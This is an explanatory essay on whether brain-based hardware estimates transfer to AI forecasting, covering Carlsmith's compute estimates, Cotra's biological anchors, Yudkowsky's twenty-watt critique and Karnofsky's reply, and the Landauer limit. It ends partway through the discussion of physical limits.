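# Whether brain-based hardware estimates transfer to AI: energy use, algorithm choice and analogies with biology

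## What a brain-based hardware estimate is

A brain-based hardware estimate uses what scientists know about the human brain to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match human abilities. For most of the history of computing, the brain was the only working example of general intelligence, so people who wanted to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) tried to work out how much computing the brain does and when somebody would be able to buy that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec published a well-known estimate of this kind in 1988. The best-known recent forecast is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and is now called Coefficient Giving. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The forecast's median date for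 TAI was about 2052.

Critics reply that brains and computers work too differently for figures about the brain to be much use in estimating what AI needs. They often point out that a brain and a computer can use very different amounts of power to do the same job, and may also need very different amounts of computation. To judge that reply, we first need to define some units and then look fairly closely at how forecasters arrive at their numbers.

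### Rates, totals and the cost of training

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a system performs each second. It is a rate, while FLOP is an amount, just as watts measure power, the energy used per second, and joules measure total energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Over a billion seconds, roughly 32 years, that adds up to 2 × 10^10 joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. Multiplying a computation rate by a lifetime in seconds gives a lifetime total in the same way. Most of the figures below are uncertain by at least one order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

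Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would let a computer do the brain's tasks. The estimate does not require the brain to perform anything resembling a FLOP. Carlsmith points out that memory and the speed at which data moves matter just as much as arithmetic in practice, but the estimate assumes the computer has enough of both.

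A hardware estimate also depends on whether it counts training, the computation used to produce a model, or inference, the computation used each time somebody runs it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, which takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Training takes more computation because it consists of running the model over and over while adjusting it. A laboratory might therefore have enough hardware to run a brain-sized model but not enough to train one.

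Every brain-based forecast takes the same three steps. The forecaster estimates how much computation biology used, assumes that AI will need a similar amount (perhaps after a correction), and uses trends in prices and budgets to predict when that much will become affordable. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied this procedure to the hardware that would run an AI. Both recognised that somebody would still have to write the software, and offered further arguments about it. Cotra applied the procedure to training, so the estimate includes part of the software problem, because training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand.

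### How much computation the brain does

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it is the best-understood major circuit in the human nervous system. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images per second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 100 × 10^6 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

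The 1988 figure was ten times lower. Moravec's retrospective *Robot Predictions Evolution* explains that it started from the same 10^9 operations per second for the retina but scaled up by number of neurons, which gave 10^13. Extrapolating the historical fall in the cost of computing put that much power in a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* also gives ten trillion operations per second, which it equates to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers.

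In the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computation at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Neurons can fire 200 times per second, but on average they fire far less often. At one calculation per connection per second, the same multiplication yields 10^14.

Carlsmith's report is the most thorough attempt at a brain-based hardware estimate. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's shorter account, summarises them. The "mechanistic" method, which carries the most weight, estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses,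 the junctions between neurons, and on the estimates Carlsmith finds most plausible each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals therefore cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A separate allowance for each neuron's "decision" whether to fire, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, gives the same range. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within that range too, though with less confidence, and guesses that the brain's other forms of signalling, such as slower chemical ones, would not add much to the total.

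The "functional" method generalises what Moravec did. It starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Carlsmith notes that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, including anticipating movement and adapting to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone. The multiplier from retina to brain ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Based on the network figures, the whole brain would need 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, compared with 10^12 to 10^15 based on Moravec's.

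Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier working at the human pace of ten pictures per second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. If classifying images occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and fully human performance would take 100 times as much computation, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rightly calls the inputs "very made-up", but the result is of some interest because it is not far from the mechanistic range.

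Carlsmith's third method uses the brain's energy budget and the physics of erasing information to set an upper limit. The fourth bases an estimate on how fast the brain moves information. For example, the research group AI Impacts estimated how fast information moves within the brain, then used the ratio of communication to arithmetic in eight leading supercomputers to convert this to 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this range but did not check it.

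Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. These are estimates of how much computing power is sufficient, which may be more than the minimum. He compares them to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better design would need far fewer. In 2020, a $10,000 graphics chip performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10^17, so hardware that could probably run such a system already existed, but running it is not the only requirement.

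### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra asked how much computation training a transformative model would take with 2020 methods. A training run has no single biological counterpart, so she set out six hypotheses, each tied to a different biological quantity, or "anchor".

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP in that time. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The central figure is only about ten times the computation that DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) puts the 2020 price of computation at about $1 for 10^17 FLOP, so 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million.

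Cotra did not believe that transformative AI could take so little computation, and moved the median up a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP. One reason was that AI systems learn from far more data than people do. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on text that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar took 10,000 lifetimes of play. Another reason was that babies may be born with useful expectations, about faces or solid objects for example, which a model would have to acquire. Cotra also drew on a brief comparison of human technologies with natural ones by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In that comparison, the brain's FLOP/s correspond to the energy an organism consumes while it operates, and lifetime FLOP correspond to the energy needed to build it. Human products tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than natural ones on consumption, and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse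 on manufacture. Cotra describes the factor of 1,000 as somewhat arbitrary.

Cotra also made an economic correction, because some company would presumably have trained a transformative model already if 10^23 FLOP were enough. The correction set the probability of any requirement below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar to about zero. It also reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the raw biological figure.

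Three of the other hypotheses concern neural networks, and the brain enters them as a measure of size. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run on about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the stretch of work that corresponds to one second of human experience. That is ten times the central brain estimate, a penalty for the cruder designs of 2020. The training cost then follows from a formula:

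training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Cotra used the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to put P at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. K and α come from experiments on how much data networks of different sizes need. With α at about 0.8, the number of training examples grows almost in proportion to the size of the model. H, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience goes into one example. The explainer *grokking bioanchors*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, defines it as the data required to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. A program that predicts the next word gets this feedback at once, but somebody who starts a company may have to wait ten years for it.

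Cotra named H as the largest source of uncertainty and split it into three bands: up to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to about a week and a half, and anything longer. The longest band has a median of roughly a year. Each step to a longer band multiplies the median training compute by about 3,000.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized model and the long horizon but replaces the parameter count with the information content of human DNA, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. The reasoning is that natural selection worked on compact genomes that code for large brains, and that researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design such a system, and found the genome more credible as a hint of how little a model must learn over long horizons.

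For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Animals with neurons go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. The typical animal over that span was tiny, so Cotra assumed a population of 10^21 animals, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s like a nematode worm. That makes 10^25 FLOP/s at any moment and 10^41 FLOP in total. Later accounts quote 10^43 or 10^45, but the report's figure is 10^41. Cotra did not adjust this figure, partly because improvements on evolution, such as a less noisy test of fitness, might roughly offset computation that the sum leaves out.

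The table gives the median requirement under each hypothesis, at 2020 levels of know-how, and the probability Cotra assigned to it.

| Hypothesis | What comes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain over 32 years | 10^28 (raw figure 10^24) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain FLOP/s, as model size | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s and bytes of DNA | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
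| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain FLOP/s, as model size | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain FLOP/s, as model size | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Nothing | Above the evolution anchor | 10% |

The weights are judgements, as Cotra says, and by Cotra's own account a reader could defend 25% for the last row. Little of the forecast rests directly on a biological total. The neural-network rows carry 65% of the weight, and they use the brain only to set the size of the model. The rest of their estimate comes from extrapolating from the machine learning of 2020. That extrapolation raises the requirement to between ten million and a hundred trillion times what a human brain computes while growing up.

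### From a requirement to a date

According to Alexander's essay, Cotra projected three trends to turn these amounts into years. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of national output. Forecasters combine such trends into "effective compute", which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 follow-up, describes the roughly constant growth of effective compute as driving the whole forecast.

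On these assumptions, the available effective compute grows about 8,000-fold in a decade, as long as spending keeps doubling. If a tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s changed the compute requirement by the same factor, it would move the forecast date by only about two and a half years, or about four once spending hit its limit. In Cotra's neural-network hypotheses, the shift would be nearly twice as large, because a larger model also needs more data. Forecasters have therefore been willing to work with such rough figures for the brain. The choice between the lifetime and evolution anchors, however, determines the answer, because they differ by 17 orders of magnitude before any adjustment.

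The resulting distribution gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, a later commentary on the report, notes that these are strictly the dates by which the computation becomes affordable. Alexander put more weight on the lifetime anchor, cut the spending limit to a tenth, and assumed slower growth, a slower fall in prices and faster progress in algorithms. The median moved only to about 2065, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because some of the changes moved the date in opposite directions. Cotra circulated the report as a draft and warned that its numbers were still in flux.

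The main dispute about these forecasts is over the assumption that a machine will need about as much computation as biology used, give or take some fixed factor. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the best-known attack on the forecasts, challenges this assumption. Neuroscientists may also revise the figure for the brain, and the price and spending trends are open to question.

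## The twenty-watt argument against comparing resources

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that a machine with human abilities must do the same, or that somebody will build one as soon as engineers can supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky asks why the brain's computation should be a better guide than its power consumption.

The question comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, argues with forecasters from several decades. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do the range of mental work that people do. In a scene set in about 2006, someone on the internet calculates that all brains over evolutionary history performed 10^43 operations and concludes that AGI is far off. Yudkowsky replies with the 20-watt question. He thinks it works equally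 well against Moravec, who counted the operations of a single brain, and he uses it against Cotra in a scene set in 2020.

### The argument in steps

The dialogue is informal, but its reasoning comes to something like this:

1. If the amount of a resource that the brain uses is in general a good guide to the amount an AGI will need, then it is a good guide for energy as well as for computation.
2. The brain uses about 20 watts. So an AGI should need about 20 watts, and should arrive once computers can have that much.
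3. That prediction is absurd.
4. So the amount of a resource that the brain uses is not, in general, a good guide to what an AGI will need.
5. People see at once that the energy comparison fails, but only because they know how brains and chips use energy. They know far less about how a brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first AGI will use it.
6. If they knew as much about computation, they would find differences just as vast, and would give up that comparison too.
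7. They should therefore give it up now.

The first four steps use a reductio ad absurdum, rejecting a rule because it has an absurd consequence. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the rule "Proves Too Much". This part of the argument is valid, and its factual premise is well established. ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945, drew about 150 kilowatts, enough to power 7,500 brains, and it was not intelligent.

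The fourth step rejects only a general rule, and a general rule can fail while some of its instances hold. For example, the number of words in a book is a good guide to how long it takes to read, even though the book's weight is a poor one. A forecaster can agree that resource comparisons are unreliable in general and still think that comparisons of computation are reliable. Yudkowsky's case against comparing computation therefore depends on the fifth and sixth steps.

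Those steps start from what biologists and engineers know about energy. The body breaks food down to make ATP, the molecule that powers cells, and neurons use ATP to pump ions back out after firing. A chip uses transistors to interrupt electric current. Knowing this, we can see no reason for the brain and the chip to consume the same amount of power. Yudkowsky argues that we lack such knowledge about computation in both brains and AI, and that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock".

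The point is easier to assess as a piece of arithmetic:

AGI's requirement = brain's use × r

Here r is the ratio of the resources an AGI needs to those a brain uses. A better estimate for the brain improves the forecast only if the forecaster also has some idea of r. Cotra set r at about ten for running a model and about a thousand for the lifetime anchor. If r could lie anywhere between a ten-billionth and ten billion, Carlsmith's work on the brain would hardly narrow the forecast. Yudkowsky holds, in effect, that nobody has grounds for giving r a narrow range.

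The last step, from what people would think if they knew more to what they should think now, follows from probability theory. Anyone who can foresee which way new facts would move their opinion should already have moved it. The prediction about the facts is open to doubt. Full knowledge of brains and AGIs would surely show that they compute in very different ways, but it might not show that they need very different amounts of computation. A gas boiler and an electric immersion heater work on different principles but deliver nearly the same energy to a tank of water, because physics fixes how much heat the water takes up. No known law fixes how much computation intelligence takes, so the example does not show that the brain estimates are right, only that a difference in mechanism does not imply a difference in quantity. Yudkowsky has separate reasons for expecting the quantities to differ,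 such as the speed at which a chip can do one step after another, but they are not part of the twenty-watt argument.

One character in the dialogue retreats to using the brain's figure only as the centre of a very wide range, and calls it a base rate. Yudkowsky replies that 20 watts would then be a base rate for an AGI's energy use, and that widening the range doesn't help if the number at its centre is irrelevant. He illustrates this with a joke law on which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could date the disaster without knowing the minimum today. If someone invents a figure of 200 and puts the cleverest living people at 190, the law gives 15 years, but that estimate is no more reliable than the invented 200. Brain-based forecasts have the same structure, because they combine a well-measured trend in the price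 of computing with a threshold that has to come from the brain.

### Why the forecast from watts fails

The absurd prediction covers both how much power an AGI will use and when it will arrive. The power prediction may not be far off. A 10^14 FLOP/s graphics chip of 2020 drew roughly 300 watts, so ten of them would provide Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s on 3 kilowatts, which is 150 times the brain's power. This calculation only illustrates the point, because it assumes that an AGI needs as much computation as the brain, but an error of about two orders of magnitude would be ordinary in this field.

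The 20-watt figure is no use, however, for predicting when AGI will arrive, because computers have used more power than that since the 1940s. A researcher who wanted to build an AGI in 1950 could get 20 watts from any wall socket but lacked nearly everything else. To predict a date, a forecaster has to track something the builders are short of.

A shortage of a resource is not enough to justify the comparison either, as a parody in *Biological Anchors* shows. A Victorian scientist wants to predict when ships will travel through space, and observes that the Moon already does. Alexander deliberately gives the Moon's diameter as about 350 kilometres, a tenth of its real size. The largest ship of 1858, the *Great Eastern*, is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length roughly every 18 years. They will be as large as the Moon after 10.8 doublings, so the scientist predicts that space travel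 will begin in 2052, which is also the median year of Cotra's forecast. Moon-sized ships were scarce in 1858, but doubling a ship's length does not bring it any closer to leaving the Earth.

Alexander grants that computation, unlike the length of ships, can stand in for understanding if there is enough of it. A computer of absurd size could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, or could re-run evolution until something intelligent appeared. Better algorithms would then be ways of doing with less computation what brute force could already do. Alexander's Victorian has a similar defence, that one could stand an enormous ship on its end and climb it into space. The comparison is fair. Even if an absurd quantity of something would be enough, a forecast should depend on whether ordinary increases, of the kind people can afford, bring the goal closer.

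### Karnofsky's conditions

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky in the same month. He did not say that forecasts from watts are absurd in principle. He described a world in which he would take one seriously, in a passage that *Biological Anchors* reproduces. In that world:

1. There is a reasonable measure of power use that leaves out gratuitous waste and counts the power that does useful computation.
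2. AI performance rises systematically as this kind of power use rises.
3. Power use is only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.
4. AI is just starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers have not managed to write down as explicit rules.
5. AI seemed to acquire insect-like abilities at around the time its power use reached an insect's.
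6. There is no clearly better measure with similar properties.

Even then, Karnofsky would treat the forecast as one tool for thinking about dates, as he does Cotra's report, and would not simply adopt its probabilities. The reply rightly shifts the dispute from the form of the argument to facts about each resource. Karnofsky thought those facts favoured computation, and they mostly do, though less clearly than the list suggests.

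**Waste.** Useful power is hard to define without referring to computation. The energy a chip spends on each operation has fallen enormously since the 1940s, so what counts as waste depends on the date. Counting only the least energy that physics allows for each operation would make the total rise and fall with the number of operations, and the forecast from watts would become a forecast from computation in different units. Computation meets this condition only in part, because a FLOP count also includes useless operations, such as multiplying zeros all day. Carlsmith's figure for the brain is at least meant to estimate the computation needed to do the brain's tasks. However, Yudkowsky expects that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient, in which case most of what Carlsmith counted is waste too.

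The evidence that computation drives AI performance is strong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that AI's improvement since 2020 has come from building large data centres, and that better techniques have multiplied the effect of computation, as Cotra assumed. According to Epoch AI figures cited in the essay, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, combining a 3.6-fold increase in physical computation with a threefold gain from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, a little under half of that growth came from algorithmic knowledge, which counting the brain's operations does not measure.

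Power use has also grown along with performance over the past decade, because larger training runs need more chips, but this correlation doesn't show that power itself improves performance. When engineers move a program to a newer chip that does the same arithmetic on half the power, the program performs no worse. When they use the saved power to run a larger model, performance usually improves. Over the long run, computing speed has risen enormously even as power fell, with the graphics chip of 2020 doing some 20 billion times as many operations per second as ENIAC on about a five-hundredth of the power.

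The timing of AI's successes fits the brain's figures for computation better than its figure for power. By 2020, AI was still below the brain's figures for computation but approaching them. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo that defends short AI timelines, put the largest neural network of the time at about a thousandth of the size of the human brain. Vision and speech recognition had begun to work well during the 2010s, about when someone who trusted those figures would have expected. Machines had, by contrast, passed the brain's 20 watts some seventy years before they could reliably recognise a face.

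Insects are an easier test of the method than the human brain. According to AI Impacts' *bugs cognitive capabilities*, a honey bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, compared with 86 billion neurons and 10^15 synapses in a human. Applying Carlsmith's rates for human neurons to the bee gives 10^8 to 10^12 FLOP/s. The image classifier in Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, in the middle of that range. So machines acquired something like an insect's ability to tell objects apart with roughly an insect's level of computation.

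The match is loose, because the range covers four orders of magnitude and a bee uses the same brain to fly and navigate. Cotra similarly judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honey bee and was about as impressive, but Alexander reasonably asked what it was supposed to be impressive at.

Scaling down the human power budget in the same way gives the bee about 0.2 milliwatts by number of neurons, or 0.02 by number of synapses. This is roughly what a solar-powered pocket calculator uses. The image classifier would need about 30 milliwatts on the 2020 chip running at full efficiency, between a hundred and two thousand times the bee's budget. Power fails this test as a basis for comparison, chiefly because engineers had more than enough milliwatts available for decades before any machine could see.

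Yudkowsky applied an insect test of his own to Moravec. In the scene set in 1988, he says that if machines could match biology once they had as much computation, the supercomputers of the day should have been doing better at matching "the agility and vision of spiders". This is a good objection on Moravec's own numbers. His 1988 figure of 10^13 operations per second is about 100 per neuron, which gives a bee 10^8. The Cray 2 supercomputer did about 10^9, enough for ten bees, but nobody could make one see as well as a single bee. Moravec's forecast would have failed Karnofsky's condition when it was new, while Cotra's roughly passed it in 2020. By then, researchers had learned how to train large networks.

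**A better measure.** Watts clearly fail this condition, since the main reason to want more power for AI is to do more computation. Knowledge is the obvious alternative to computation as a measure. Yudkowsky divides the problem into the computing power available, the state of knowledge about how to build minds, and the computing power an AGI would need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a graph. He compares forecasters who focus on it to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Karnofsky can accept all of this and still say that no better measure exists, because nobody has a unit for knowledge. That makes computation the best measure available, though it could still be a bad one.

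### Matching the brain's software and matching its hardware

Karnofsky also made a more general claim. There is more reason, he thinks, to expect that scientists can use computation about as efficiently as the brain does than to expect that they can use power about as efficiently. The first is a matter of software and the second of hardware. He offered this as a plausible starting assumption, without much argument, but one can give an argument for it by splitting the comparison of power into two ratios:

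power ratio = (operations used by the AI ÷ operations used by the brain) × (energy per operation in the chip ÷ energy per operation in the brain)

The first ratio is r from the earlier formula. A comparison of power depends on both r and a second unknown. Unless the errors in the two cancel, an estimate based on watts is at least as uncertain as one based on computation. Yudkowsky treats the two comparisons as equally bad, but the extra unknown is a reason to think the comparison of power is worse.

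It does not make r small, however. Evolution had good reasons to economise on computation, so engineers may not easily equal it. Kokotajlo points out that a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth and movement harder, so natural selection would favour clever built-in shortcuts over sheer size. Signals between neurons use energy, so pressure to save energy was also pressure to save signals. How well engineers can do without those shortcuts is an empirical question, and Karnofsky's assumption does not settle it. He added that he would not bet on the first AGI, if it arrives in the coming decades, having software well over a hundred times as efficient as the brain's. Yudkowsky is sure that such software is possible in principle, but says he knows much less about when anyone will write it.

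### When a resource is a key variable

Computation, unlike watts or the length of ships, has a claim to be a key variable, meaning the quantity whose growth mainly decides when a technology becomes feasible. The term is from Kokotajlo, who proposes size and training time as the key variables for AI, and an engine's power relative to its weight as the one for flight. Kokotajlo admits in a footnote to not having said what "key variables" means, but the essay explains how they work. More of a key variable makes it easier to find a design that succeeds, though it need not make any particular design succeed. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would not have flown with an engine a hundred times as powerful. If a brain-sized network trained for a human lifetime proves too hard to get right, researchers can try one that is ten times larger and trained for ten times as long, which will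 give them more ways to get it right.

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave a historical reason for putting computation in this role. The computation available for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, whereas the human labour devoted to it has grown by only a few. Of the inputs that forecasters can measure, computation has changed the most, and much of the progress in software happened because researchers could experiment on faster machines. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that constant labour does not mean constant knowledge, since a fixed number of researchers still add to what is known every year.

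Mark Xu, another AI alignment researcher, offered a model that would reconcile the two. In it, each algorithm has a range within which additional computation improves its results, and beyond that range the returns drop off steeply. New algorithms help mainly by extending the range. If researchers usually find a suitable algorithm soon after the computation for it becomes available, performance will rise fairly smoothly with computation even though the algorithms keep changing. Kosoy found it suspicious that a single smooth relation would hold across algorithms that have little in common. The record since 2020 broadly fits Xu's model, but it covers only one family of methods, neural networks trained on large amounts of data, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if researchers moved to something quite different.

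So the reductio refutes the rule that any resource can be used for the comparison, and with it comparisons like the ones with watts and the Moon, but it does not refute a comparison based on a key variable. Yudkowsky could grant this and still keep most of his conclusion. If computation is a key variable, more of it brings AGI closer, but we can't infer from this how much is enough. The brain's figure is a sensible threshold only if r is close to one, or if forecasters can estimate r in some other way.

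### Xu's concession

Cotra tried to deal with this by stating the requirement at 2020 levels of know-how and then correcting for better algorithms. Xu defended the approach because the rate of improvement seems fairly predictable, but he conceded that the starting figure might be wrong in the way a "1950-watt-equivalent" would be.

ENIAC performed about 5,000 additions per second on 150 kilowatts, or one addition for every 30 joules. At that efficiency, 10^15 operations per second would take roughly 3 × 10^16 watts, more than a thousand times what humanity uses today. A forecaster in 1950 could have taken this as the power requirement for AGI and reduced it each year as machines became more energy-efficient. With the right trend, the forecast would have reached the 3 kilowatts of 2020. But it would have depended on the figure of 10^15, which somebody who thought only in watts could not have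 found. FLOP at 2020 levels of know-how, the measure in Cotra's forecast, may be as remote as watts from whatever determines when AGI becomes possible.

There is some reason to take the parallel seriously. Between ENIAC and the chip of 2020, operations per joule rose by about 13 orders of magnitude in 75 years, or 1.7 per decade. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI recently estimated, the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by nearly five orders of magnitude per decade. That rate may not last, but while it does, a requirement stated in FLOP goes out of date faster than one stated in watts did, and the forecast depends heavily on correcting accurately for algorithmic progress.

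Kosoy asked Xu a more basic question, whether a requirement in 2020 FLOP means anything. If 2020 methods stop improving at some size, no realistic amount of computation would make them transformative, and there is no number to estimate. Kokotajlo, who joined in the comments, guessed that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods, and reported that Cotra put the chance at about 50%. Kosoy answered that she had asked what the quantity means, and that a guess at its size did not help. She also doubted the assumption behind most of Cotra's forecast, that a brain-sized network would perform like a brain under current algorithms. Kokotajlo replied that he did not put much weight on that assumption.

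## How close the brain comes to physical limits

Although the brain's 20-watt power budget is no guide to when AGI will arrive, several writers have compared it with the minimum that physics allows to argue about how much computation the brain does and how efficiently. Carlsmith uses the comparison to cap his estimate of the brain's computation. Yudkowsky takes it as a sign that the brain is badly inefficient, in both its algorithms and its cells. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, thinks Yudkowsky has the physics wrong and that the brain is close to the best any practical machine could do.

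### Where the 20 watts go

Most of the energy the brain spends on signalling goes into moving ions, which are electrically charged atoms. A neuron pumps sodium out and potassium in, which keeps a voltage of about 70 millivolts across its outer membrane. To send a pulse, or "spike", it opens channels in the membrane and lets ions rush through. The spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, where it releases chemicals that open channels in the next neurons, letting more ions flow. The pumps then use ATP to push the ions back.

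In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published a widely used energy budget for rodent grey matter. They attributed 47% of signalling energy to spikes, 34% to the currents that spikes set off in receiving neurons, and 13% to maintaining the resting voltage. Carlsmith cites different estimates, including one in which spikes use only 17% of the energy in grey matter and another in which the neocortex uses 28% of its energy to maintain its neurons' resting voltage. Upkeep unrelated to signalling, such as making proteins and fats, takes perhaps a quarter of the energy in the cortex's grey matter and 40% in the whole brain.

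The brain uses so much energy at rest that thinking hard adds little to the total. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that effortful tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025).

How much of the brain's 20 watts goes to computation depends on what counts as computation. In a 2021 analysis of energy use in the human cortex, William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that neurons use 0.1 watts to combine their inputs, which they counted as computation, and 3.5 watts to send the results to other neurons, which they counted as communication. Much of the rest goes to other parts of the brain, to upkeep, and to the heat that cells give off when they turn glucose into ATP. By this definition, computation in the cortex uses about 0.5% of the brain's power. The division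 is somewhat artificial, because neurons can't compute without receiving signals.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer cannot erase information without giving off heat. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit may be in either of two states. Erasing the bit sets the cell to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves only one possible state. Entropy measures the number of possible states, and under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. When the cell loses entropy, its surroundings must therefore gain at least as much, in the form of heat.

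Temperature sets the price. Jess Riedel, a physicist whom Carlsmith consulted, explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that temperature is the exchange rate between energy and entropy. The hotter the surroundings, the more energy it takes to push a given amount of entropy into them. The least energy that can erase one bit, known as the Landauer limit, is

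energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain runs at about 310 kelvin, or 37°C. Cold air outside the head does not help, because the brain has to get rid of its heat through the blood and skull. The limit for a brain is therefore

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

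and a budget of 20 watts allows at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Theorists still argue about the details, but most physicists accept the principle, and experiments support it. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first measurement of the heat released by erasing a single bit. The experimenters used a laser to hold a tiny bead in a trap with two wells, which represented 0 and 1, and tracked the bead as it moved between them.

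### From erased bits to FLOP

Carlsmith's limit method uses this figure to set an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. The calculation would be simple if the brain did arithmetic as a computer does. A FLOP combines two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits unless the computer keeps a copy of an input. An ideal computer with the brain's power and temperature could perform about 9 × 10^20 of these 8-bit FLOP per second. Practical circuits also erase bits at intermediate steps. The most efficient digital multiplier that Carlsmith found erases 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP per second.

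There is no reason to think that the brain does arithmetic in this way, so Carlsmith must also assume that a computer would need at most one FLOP to reproduce whatever the brain does for each bit it erases. Physics does not guarantee this, as Carlsmith illustrates by adapting the comparison with an old bridge. Suppose each brick takes a pound of mortar, and we know only that the builders used 100,000 pounds. A brick bridge would then have at most 100,000 bricks, but if the bridge is made of steel, we can't work out from the mortar how many bricks would replace it.

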